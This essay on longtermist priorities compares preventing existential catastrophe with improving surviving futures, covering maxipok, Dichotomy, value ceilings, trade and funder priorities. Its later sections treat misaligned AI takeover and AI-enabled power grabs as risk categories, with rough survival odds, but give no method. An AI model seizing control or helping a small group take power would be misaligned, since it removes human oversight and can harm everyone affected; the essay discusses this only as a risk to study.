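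In the online discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one reader objected that maxipok can't be false because it is a heuristic. The reader argued that it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. This is a fair point, because a single invented case can't refute something that Bostrom called "at best" a rule of thumb.

However, *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a stronger version of maxipok, which concerns the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. In this version, any action with close to the greatest possible overall impact must also have close to the greatest possible existential impact. MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this with a requirement that any action achieving 90% of the best overall impact must achieve at least 88% of the best existential impact. If the foundation's choice were one of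 those decisions, Project B would be a counterexample, since it does the most good but has no existential impact.

The same reader wasn't sure that Bostrom would have accepted such a strong claim, and wanted practical help finding better actions as well as an argument that they exist. MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The choice about the world government easily qualifies, at about 4%. Any danger with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction also qualifies, if we could remove it. This test includes more problems than maxipok does, but it is less useful for choosing among them.

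### What counts as a catastrophe

MacAskill and Assadi's formula sets the value of an existential catastrophe at zero. Ord does much the same, and said in the discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that keeping the curve at zero after extinction greatly simplifies the analysis. The simplification matters little if a catastrophe leaves only a little value. Ord thinks that at most about a tenth of the future's value could remain after an existential catastrophe. If a tenth did remain, preventing the catastrophe would be worth 10% less than his formula implies.

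The simplification matters much more if some catastrophes are worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the average catastrophe is worth minus 50 units because some involve mass suffering, while other futures are worth 100. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then add 1.5 units instead of 1. Making the catastrophes half as bad would add 5 units (20% of 25), but it would change neither P nor K, so the formula, like maxipok, gives it no value. MacAskill had raised a similar worry about Ord's framework. If AI systems with the wrong goals take over, it would be far worse for them to promote suffering than something worthless, and we may be able to affect which happens.

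The split also depends on what we count as a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 40% chance of a permanent tyranny worth 5 units and a 40% chance of a good future worth 100. A project shifts ten percentage points of probability from the tyranny to the good future. Expected value rises by 9.5 units, from 42 to 51.5, whether or not we count the tyranny as a catastrophe.

| | Tyranny counts as a catastrophe | Tyranny doesn't count |
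|---|---|---|
| Chance of no catastrophe (P) | Rises from 40% to 50% | Stays at 80% |
| Value given no catastrophe (K) | Stays at 100 | Rises from 52.5 to about 64.4 |
| Existential impact | 10 | 0 |
| Trajectory impact | 0 | 9.5 |

Moving the threshold turns a project that is entirely about preventing catastrophe into one that is entirely about improving the future. (The first column gives 10 instead of 9.5 because the formula treats the tyranny as worth nothing when it is really worth 5.)

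In practice, authors put the threshold in very different places. By Ord's standard of about a tenth, a future worth 5% of what it might have been is an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the technical supplement to MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. On that definition, the tyranny counts as survival, and so does a future of astronomical suffering, because its value is far below zero. MacAskill admits in a note that some AI takeovers and human coups fall on one side of the line and some on the other, which "can be unintuitive", but says he couldn't find a better division.

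### The case from room for improvement

In the main essays, MacAskill argues that improving the future has greater *scale* than preventing catastrophe, meaning there is more value to gain. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Multiplying Surviving by Flourishing gives a rough measure of how good we should expect the future to be.

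MacAskill's main example has Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, so we should expect 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving futures as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, though he puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%.

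The ratio varies widely with the inputs. Perfecting the future is worth only 1.9 times as much as eliminating the risk if Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, but 9,801 times as much if they are 99% and 1%. Flourishing has the larger scale whenever it is the lower of the two percentages. In the online discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill noted that if Flourishing is 10%, the argument holds as long as existential risk this century is below 90%, although it gets much weaker as the risk rises.

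But we can't infer where the next million dollars will do the most good from the value of a complete solution. As in Ord's framework, equal proportional improvements are worth the same. Raising Surviving from 80% to 80.8% and raising Flourishing from 10% to 10.1% are both 1% increases, and each adds 0.08 points. The factor of 36 arises because Surviving can increase by at most a quarter, while Flourishing could rise to ten times its current level.

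Suppose a grant could close 1% of the gap in Surviving, raising it from 80% to 80.2%. With Flourishing at 10%, that adds 0.02 percentage points to expected value. To match it, the same money would have to raise Flourishing from 10% to 10.025%. That would make the entire long-term future a quarter of a per cent better, and someone still has to show that a grant of that size could do it.

The size of the gap also depends on how good the best feasible future is. Suppose we learned that the best feasible future was ten times better than we had thought, but the future we should expect was no better. Flourishing would fall from 10% to 1% and the ratio would rise from 36 to 396, but no project would do more good than before.

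Another Forethought argument, based on a point by the researcher Phil Trammell, bears more directly on the value of preventing catastrophe. A world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world is badly run. Expected Flourishing is then 1.9% rather than 10%, the average of the two cases, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.

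The correlation could also go the other way. If a given amount of computing can achieve much more than we realise, AI will be more dangerous, but we will also be able to create more value with the same resources. Forethought considers this weaker than Trammell's point but accepts that the question is debatable.

Preventing human extinction is also worth less if someone else would take our place. MacAskill thought it would be reasonable to put a 90% chance on another intelligent species evolving on Earth and building a technological civilisation, and a 90% chance on aliens settling the parts of space that we would have reached. If these chances are independent and the replacements would do as well as us, there is only a 1% chance that extinction would leave those parts of space unused. Forethought's estimates are lower, above 50% for another species on Earth and about 50% for aliens. If both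 were 50%, preventing human extinction would still be worth a quarter of its usual value. This discount doesn't apply to stopping a worthless AI that would spread through space, since the AI would block the replacements too.

Besides scale, MacAskill considers how neglected each problem is and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Forethought guesses that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable, partly because many obvious improvements need political agreement. It treats the differences in neglectedness and tractability as roughly cancelling out, and concludes that work on Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as work on Surviving.

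If we take these guesses literally, Flourishing comes out about 100 times better than Surviving when neglectedness and tractability cancel out, and still 10 times better if it is only 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable. But Forethought also gives a range for scale, from 1.9 to 9,801, and the result then runs from Surviving being about five times better to Flourishing being almost 100,000 times better. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and gives it as his reason for not being confident that work on Flourishing should come first.

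## Whether surviving civilisations would mostly end up near the best outcome

Maxipok ignores differences between OK outcomes, which makes sense for the biggest decisions only if those differences are small or nobody can affect them. Bostrom told Beckstead in 2013 that his concept works best when the likely futures are either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* states that idea precisely and tests it.

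MacAskill and Assadi test a strong version of maxipok. Under this version, any action in the highest-stakes decisions that has close to the greatest possible overall impact (say, 90% of it) must also have close to the greatest possible existential impact (say, 88% of it).

The supporting assumption, called Dichotomy, is that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to be either close to zero or close to some very high value. Under this assumption, no action can produce futures outside those two clusters.

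MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions to get from Dichotomy to maxipok. One is that we can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the catastrophe cluster. The other is that shifting a future within its cluster changes its value very little compared with the difference in value between the clusters.

Suppose the best available action adds 100 units, and no action gains or loses more than 1 unit by making the surviving futures better or worse. A near-best action adds at least 90 units, so at least 89 must come from its existential impact. No action can have an existential impact above 101, because it would add more than 100 units in total even after losing 1. The near-best action therefore has at least 89/101, or 88%, of the greatest possible existential impact.

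The clusters have to be very narrow for this argument to work. In the earlier example, where surviving futures are worth between 99 and 100 units, raising them all to 100 adds only 0.4 units, but cutting the risk by one percentage point adds only about 1. Differences within the cluster are negligible only if they are small compared with the value of the risk reductions people can achieve.

Dichotomy, the claim that few possible futures are of middling value, seems unlikely at first. A permanent world dictator, for example, could make the future wonderful, terrible or anything in between. Defenders of Dichotomy need a reason to expect so few of the outcomes in between.

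### Do good societies become excellent ones?

Decent civilisations might keep improving. MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom's remark about good civilisations approaching the "optimal track" to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90%. In a more extreme version of this view, nearly all surviving civilisations end up alike, perhaps because competition pushes them towards the same mediocre society. Dichotomy would still hold, since no surviving future would be much better than another.

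One argument for convergence on something good is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Extra spending on themselves matters less and less, but extra spending on doing good keeps roughly the same importance.

For example, let f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = y. This person keeps the first 100 units and gives away the rest, because beyond that point they value another unit for themselves less than a unit for others. They give away nothing from a budget of 100 units, but 99.99% of a budget of a million. If they cared a hundred times less about doing good, they would keep 10,000 units but still give away 99% of the million. So if our descendants are millions of times richer than us, they could devote most of their resources to doing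 good even if they cared about it only faintly.

The weakness of this argument is that people may have other wishes that can never be fully satisfied. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. One person can satisfy a wish to be the richest person alive, but if many people have that wish, they can compete forever. And those who do spend their fortunes on moral aims may have the wrong aims, such as building endless temples to their god.

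Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds some evidence from today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. These figures are a poor guide to how people millions of times richer would behave, and they leave out any donations that billionaires plan to make late in life. Still, they are some evidence that great wealth alone doesn't make people spend mostly on others.

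A reader of *Against Maxipok* gave another reason to expect agreement. If two people both want to do whatever is right, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence, and pooling what they know should bring their views together. New information will not settle a dispute between someone who just wants to help chickens and someone who just wants to help cows. The theorems behind this argument assume that people start with the same prior probabilities, which is a strong assumption in ethics. Forethought also doubts that many people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Politicians, for instance, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken.

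A dictator could discover what is right and not care. If believing something is right tends to make people do it, a dictator who likes their present plans has a reason to avoid moral arguments. They could also commit their resources to those plans irreversibly, so changing their mind later would make no difference. And they would have no rivals to force them to change course.

Present-day moral agreement is weak evidence that values will converge later, because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different values can agree on them. Forethought compares us to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They must still be close together, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress isn't very reassuring either. Much of it happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which is impossible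 for the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day and for people who will never exist unless we create them.

The essay also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may be so far from what people want that learning them would change little. If they don't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up in the same place, however long they reflect. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Each might then think the other's ideal future would lose almost all the value it could have had.

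None of this shows that convergence won't happen. But Dichotomy needs it to be very likely, and the case for that is weak.

### A ceiling on value

Near-best futures would also be common if there were a limit to how good things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers theories of the form

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i in outcome o, or zero if that person never exists. The function f always increases with total wellbeing but never exceeds a fixed ceiling.

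A simple example for positive totals is f(W) = W/(W + 1), where W is total wellbeing and the ceiling is 1. A future with a total of 9 is worth 0.9, and one with a thousand times as much wellbeing is worth only 0.9999. If the ceiling is low enough, most surviving civilisations will get close to it.

This fits many people's intuitions about what MacAskill and Assadi call "Common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they choose. There is no war, nature is thriving, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Hardly anyone would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling explains this reluctance, and it also avoids the recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

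But if the ceiling on value is too high, most futures won't get near it. If it is so low that we have almost reached it already, a long future would add very little, and the usual longtermist case for preventing extinction would fail.

Another problem is that the formula counts everyone in the universe. With f(W) = W/(W + 1) and nobody else around, adding 100 units of wellbeing is worth about twice as much as adding 1. If distant civilisations already have a million units, adding 100 is worth almost exactly 100 times as much as adding 1. Humanity's contribution is then too small for the curve to bend noticeably, so a much larger civilisation is again much better, and Common-sense utopia is far from the best we could do.

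This result depends on the shape of the curve. MacAskill and Assadi's own example of a suitable function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which approaches its ceiling exponentially. If f(W) = tanh(W), adding 100 units to the distant million is worth only about 1.16 times as much as adding 1. Their objection therefore succeeds against only some theories with a ceiling.

Another way to avoid the problem is to adopt a theory that limits only the value of the difference humanity makes. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, objects that such theories violate a principle called stochastic dominance. They can rank one gamble above another even when the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

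Suffering is a more serious difficulty. Suppose that vast numbers of beings throughout the solar system will live in agony, and that a new technology would either painlessly prevent this future or make it ten times larger. It seems reasonable to use the technology only if the chance of the larger future is below 10%. This judgement treats ten times as much suffering as ten times as bad, with no sign of a limit on how bad a future can be.

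If goodness has a ceiling and badness has no floor, survival could be bad in expectation. We could reach about 10²² star systems. If a happy civilisation around one star is close to the ceiling, using all those systems to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of that outcome just above one in 10²² would make extinction preferable, and maxipok would be very bad advice.

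One reader doubted that the far future would contain many lives not worth living, since people could choose to end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates to carry out a threat. But farmed animals can't choose to end their lives, and future beings might not be able to either. The argument would also have to lower the probability of the worst futures to below one in 10²², and it seems far too weak to do that.

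*No Easy Eutopia* shows that it also matters whether we apply the ceiling before or after subtracting the bad from the good. Suppose we apply it to the good alone, Common-sense utopia is halfway to that ceiling, and an equal amount of suffering is equally bad. Then even if a civilisation filled 10²² star systems with happiness, one hellish system would remove about half of the future's value.

If we subtract the bad from the good first, one hellish system hardly matters, but this approach has a different odd implication. If happy galaxies exactly offset a million galaxies of suffering, the total value is zero. Adding one happy civilisation around one star would then raise the total at least halfway to the ceiling.

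Someone can still use a ceiling on value to defend Dichotomy if they apply it only to humanity's contribution, subtract the bad from the good before applying it, and find a way to stop possible hells from outweighing everything else. But the resulting theory is much less natural than the original intuition.

### If the best is a thousand times better

Dichotomy could also be true because the best use of resources is enormously better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most happiness per joule. Future people would then either make valorium or make something worth almost nothing by comparison.

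To make this precise, MacAskill and Assadi consider the ways future people might use resources if humanity doesn't die out soon, weighted by how likely they are. They exclude uses that do no good and uses at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. They hypothesise that the remaining uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the very best uses, meaning those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one.

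The best outcome has to be compared with what future people are likely to do, not with every possible arrangement of matter. Nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, but that doesn't show that people are unlikely to produce a valuable one. Nearly all possible arrangements also fail to be cars, and General Motors still makes cars.

The evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from reports of intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

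Weber-Fechner laws are evidence for the opposite view. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the physical stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation, and a thousandfold increase adds only about ten such steps. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. The two kinds of evidence could both be right if the pattern holds within each type of experience but not between types. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

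People's preferences also count somewhat against the hypothesis. Suppose you could have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience possible for any being followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Most people would probably take the ten years, or at least hesitate, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than their own best. But perhaps they can't imagine how good that experience would be. Natural selection favoured terrible pain more strongly than overwhelming joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds with a different history might feel far greater joy.

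MacAskill's two papers differ in tone here. *No Easy Eutopia* considers it likely that a few uses of resources will be far better than the rest, while *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism about the thousandfold claim. Agnosticism seems right, because a factor of two between someone's two most intense experiences is weak evidence for a factor of a thousand between two ways of using a galaxy. If beauty or knowledge has value in itself, it is even harder to know what to compare.

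### Dividing up the stars

Even if valorium exists, some groups might produce it while others don't. Suppose the groups that produce it control 30% of all resources, and everyone else creates a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. The future is then worth about 30% of the best possible. If the valorium producers controlled 31% instead, the future would be worth about 31% of the best possible. That gain is as large as the gain from many projects that prevent an existential catastrophe, even though no such catastrophe was prevented.

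MacAskill and Assadi think that a group might be able to defend a star system against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous, targets light-years away are hard to hit, and the group could use defences such as clouds of dust. If so, the first division of space could be permanent.

The reader who suggested pooling information thought that a division among very many groups might *support* Dichotomy, because the differences would average out. If 10,000 equally large groups each had an independent 30% chance of making valorium, almost every surviving future would be worth between 29% and 31% of the best. Avoiding early extinction might then matter more than anything else. However, the groups' chances probably wouldn't be independent, since they would share a history and perhaps the same AI advisers. If better values at the start raised each group's chance from 30% to 33%, every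 surviving future would become about a tenth better. The reader's argument therefore depends on their expectation that the average would be hard to influence.

Trade might bring a divided future close to the best one. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think the world is better. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing future suffering, had made a similar case in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), arguing that groups with different values may do better by making a deal than by fighting for complete control.

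Trade between groups with different values could produce huge gains. Suppose most people want Common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and let the utilitarians use the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Both groups would get almost everything they want. Forethought also suggests "hybrid goods". If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could fill the universe with blissful, wise beings.

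Trade works less well between groups that always want more resources and have very specific ideas about how to use them. If two such groups each control half the universe, each gets 50% of what it wants. Each could get 80% if they used all their resources for a hybrid of their goals that both considered 80% as good as their own ideal, but there may be no such hybrid. For example, two groups that worship different gods might have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

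How much people with the right values can achieve then depends on how many resources they start with. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose desires grow in proportion to their resources as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred of that group would be. The altruists would also have to agree with each other.

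Bargaining can make things worse, too. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless he pays her. If people carry out even a small fraction of such threats, and suffering counts for much more than happiness, the future could lose most of its value. A majority might also ban what a minority values most. *How to make the future better* also points out that a dictator would have nobody left to trade with.

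Some trades are possible only before people know who will be powerful. Two countries that each might lose a race for dominance can insure each other by agreeing to share the winnings, but once one has won, it has nothing to gain from the deal. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* uses this point to challenge the usual advice to put off permanent decisions until we understand more. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.)

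In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer study.

### Averaging over moral theories

Uncertainty also seems to count against Dichotomy. Suppose we think it equally likely that surviving futures are all nearly perfect or that their value is spread evenly from the worst to the best. We should then give substantial probability to futures in the middle, even though there are none under the first theory.

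But simple averaging can mislead if the stakes are higher under one theory than the other. Suppose we are 90% confident that the best use of resources is ten times as good as an ordinary one, and 10% confident that it is a thousand times as good. The average depends on whether we assume that the ordinary use or the best use has the same value under both theories.

| What the theories agree on | Ordinary use, on average | Best use, on average | Ratio |
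|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary use is worth 1 | 1 | 109 | 109 |
| The best use is worth 100 | 9.01 | 100 | About 11 |

In the first row, the less likely theory provides 100 of the 109 units, so we should act almost as if it were true. In the second row, that theory makes little difference.

Both methods have problems. With the first, very unlikely theories can dominate the average. If we moved 1% of our confidence to a theory on which the best use is 100,000 times as good, the average would rise from 109 to about 1,100. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that it is ten billion times as good would add another million. We can always find a less likely theory that puts the value higher still, just as the devil can always offer Beckstead and Thomas's ticket holder a bigger prize at lower odds.

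Giving the best feasible future the same value under every theory has the opposite problem. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this rule, that discovery would have cut the weight of theories with no upper limit on value by a factor of over a billion. That would be absurd, because the size of the universe is no reason to take a moral theory less seriously.

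MacAskill and Assadi find that none of the usual methods of comparing theories makes the best outcomes more valuable on theories with a low ceiling on value than on theories without one. So uncertainty about which theory is correct doesn't support Dichotomy in that case. It could support the version based on valorium, but only with a method of comparison that tends to let the most extreme theories determine the result.

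### The best case for two clusters

The most promising defence of Dichotomy starts from the claim that great futures are hard to reach, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also accept. They suggest treating the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. One serious mistake, perhaps about how to treat artificial minds, can ruin a future that is excellent in every other way.

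If there are five factors and each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand futures is worth more than 0.48. But this model assumes that a civilisation that gets one thing right is no more likely to get the others right.

Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the opposite assumption in *Beyond Maxipok*. He thinks a great future requires so many correct decisions that no civilisation will make them all by luck. A civilisation that achieves one must therefore have some way of making good decisions consistently, and he thinks such a civilisation will probably get nearly everything right.

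Suppose there are twenty such decisions. A civilisation with a 50% chance of getting each one right has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. If the chance for each decision is 99%, the chance of getting them all right is 82%. Futures then divide into those with a reliable way of making decisions and those without one. At 90% reliability, the chance of getting every decision right is only 12%, so people would also need to notice and correct mistakes. Cotton-Barratt expects a civilisation that decides well to pass on equally good or better ways of deciding.

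He presents all this tentatively, and allows a small chance of hellish futures and of futures in which different groups divide up space. He thinks trade makes these divided, partly good futures less likely and sets them aside, although they are the strongest objection to Dichotomy. His defence therefore depends heavily on trade working well even between groups that always want more.

As well as preventing catastrophe, Cotton-Barratt wants to make it more likely that the world develops what he calls "good reflective governance", by encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation without committing to a particular system yet. Permanently failing to develop such governance could itself be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because it would leave a flawed future worth a small fraction of what was possible. In that case, following maxipok would mean working on institutions and values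 as well as on weapons and diseases.

Cotton-Barratt proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy in the online discussion of *Against Maxipok*. He suggested that *most* changes that permanently move us away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. He accepted exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

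This weaker claim would change the verdict on MacAskill and Assadi's hypothetical strong world government, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future permanently 5% worse. If permanent authoritarian control usually destroys over 90% of the future's value, following maxipok would also mean rejecting that government. The example counts against maxipok only because MacAskill and Assadi stipulate a loss too small to be a catastrophe. Such losses are possible, but nobody has shown how common they would be, and a rule of thumb can be useful despite some exceptions.

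Another reader defended maxipok because people with different values can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Maxipok could therefore be a good basis for international agreements even if individual altruists can sometimes do more good by improving the futures in which we survive.

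## What longtermist funders, advisers and researchers worked on

In 2012, Bostrom observed that most discussion of existential risk had been about extinction alone. He described three other classes of existential risk that humanity would survive, and thought them comparably serious. A year later, Beckstead argued that smaller lasting improvements might matter too. In theory, then, altruists had much more to work on than keeping humanity alive, and that work falls into four groups.

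| Group | Example | Does it reduce existential risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | Stopping an engineered pandemic from killing everyone | Yes |
| Preventing a takeover that people might survive | Stopping an AI system, or a few people using AI, from seizing permanent control | Yes, if the future would otherwise be drastically worse |
| Preventing other drastic losses | Helping the survivors of a nuclear war grow food and rebuild | Yes, if they would otherwise never recover |
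| Non-drastic improvement | Making the values of a surviving civilisation slightly better | No |

In recent years, longtermist funders have spent most of their money on AI safety, with biosecurity a distant second. Biosecurity is mainly meant to prevent extinction, although a pandemic that left survivors could also cause a collapse. AI safety is much harder to classify.

### Why AI alignment is hard to place

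AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It belongs in the first two groups, because a misaligned system that took control might either kill everyone or leave some people alive.

One reader of *Announcing*, a 2025 EA Forum post, guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a one-in-three chance of killing nearly all humans within a century. If that is right, people would survive about two-thirds of the takeovers that alignment research might prevent.

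Even an AI takeover that killed everyone might not count as extinction, because Bostrom's definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and an AI system built on Earth is arguably an example of it.

The Forum user jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected to sorting work into these two categories because efforts to prevent existential risk mostly reduce the risk of extinction and improve the surviving futures at the same time. This overlap is a good reason not to expect a clean division of the budget, but it matters less for projects that mainly serve one aim, such as tracking asteroids or deciding who should own distant stars.

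### What the advisers put first

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates of existential risk. They cover the next hundred years, and Ord warned that they could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
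| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

These estimates cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and the difference could be large for AI. If the Forum reader's one-in-three guess is right, Ord's 10% for AI consists of about 3% for human extinction and 7% for takeovers that some people survive. Those takeovers would then be the largest risk in the table, twice as likely as a catastrophe from engineered pandemics. This calculation combines two people's rough guesses, so it only illustrates how much of the AI risk could be something other than extinction.

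Ord took survivable catastrophes seriously. He divided them into collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia, and sorted dystopias by whether anyone wants them. Competition might push the world into a dystopia that nobody wants, a small group might impose one on everyone else, or most people might welcome a future that is actually terrible. His examples of the last kind include a world that gives up technological progress and a world that never recognises some serious injustice. He therefore treated at least one form of stagnation as dystopia. But his table has no separate row for stagnation or dystopia, and dystopia gets one section in a chapter that also covers pandemics and AI.

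80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, had similar priorities in the early 2020s. It ranked AI and engineered pandemics at the top of its list of problems. It also listed stable totalitarianism, artificial sentience, extreme suffering in the future and space governance as less developed issues that might be as pressing. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the transition to AGI go well, an aim broad enough to include work from all four groups.

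### People who worked on the quality of the future

A few organisations had been working for years on the quality of the future. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering study how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Most of the futures they want to prevent would also be existential catastrophes.

The Sentience Institute studies moral circle expansion, which means getting people to consider the interests of more kinds of beings, such as farmed animals and perhaps digital minds. Expanding the circle could be a non-drastic improvement if it would have grown fairly wide anyway. It could also prevent a drastic loss if our descendants would otherwise create trillions of suffering minds without realizing it.

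*Existential Choices Debate Week*, a collection of Forum posts from 2025, includes one contributor's summaries of their own earlier essays. In one essay, the contributor discusses spreading good values as a way to influence the far future. In another, they argue that "disappointing futures" might matter as much as existential risks, because humanity could avoid extinction and still miss out on more than 99% of its potential. This distinction assumes that "existential risk" means something close to extinction, since Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include permanently losing that much potential.

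The largest early attempt to fund a broader range of work was the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran in 2022 with MacAskill on the team. It gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its published areas of interest included AI and biological risks, but also "values and reflective processes", "epistemic institutions", economic growth, relations between the great powers and space governance. Several of these are close to the broad strategies in Beckstead's dissertation. The list doesn't show what the fund spent on each area, and the fund had little time to build a record of spending. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned less than a year after its launch.

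Forethought has since become the main home for this kind of research. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues there examined how a small group might use AI to seize power over a country. MacAskill and others wrote about the legal status of digital minds and about who will control resources in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* has some practical suggestions:

- governments could write major treaties on digital rights and space so that they lapse unless countries renew them
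- countries could temporarily ban anyone from settling or acquiring resources in space
- they could also make sure that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern AGI

Much of this agenda, such as preventing coups, could also reduce existential risk. A temporary ban on claiming other star systems is a clearer case of non-drastic improvement, since it might mainly make the division of space somewhat fairer or wiser among civilisations that would have done reasonably well anyway.

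In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this field, reported that several of its longest-serving staff working on big-picture AI strategy, including Davidson, had left during 2025. It named Forethought as one of the places where such work can now thrive. It added that turning a good theoretical paper into a funding plan is a large step, and that rebuilding an AI research team to help with grantmaking might be a priority for 2026. Forethought's growth therefore reflects both staff moving from a funder to a research group and an increase in the amount of research.

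### The 2025 debate week

The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, has a regular survey in which people rate causes such as AI risk and biosecurity. The ratings don't show whether someone who rates AI highly wants to prevent extinction or improve the future. From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate meant to separate these aims.

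Users placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the claim that efforts aimed at "reducing the chance of our extinction" are better, "on the margin", than efforts to make the futures in which we survive more valuable. *Announcing* defines the terms in its notes. "On the margin" means that voters should think about where the next talented person or the next funder could do the most good. "Our" refers to all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Anything else that would make the future better counts as increasing its value, including preventing an immortal dictatorship or permanent pre-industrial poverty.

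Under those definitions, someone who fully accepted maxipok could have voted either way. For example, a person who thought permanent tyranny was the greatest existential risk, and that nothing mattered more than preventing it, should have disagreed with the claim.

AI takeover was the hardest case to classify. The organisers decided that if conscious AI systems killed all humans but went on to live good lives, this would not count as extinction. During the week, one organiser suggested that such a takeover should count if the AI systems were not conscious or had no moral value. A reader objected that people who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about what extinction is.

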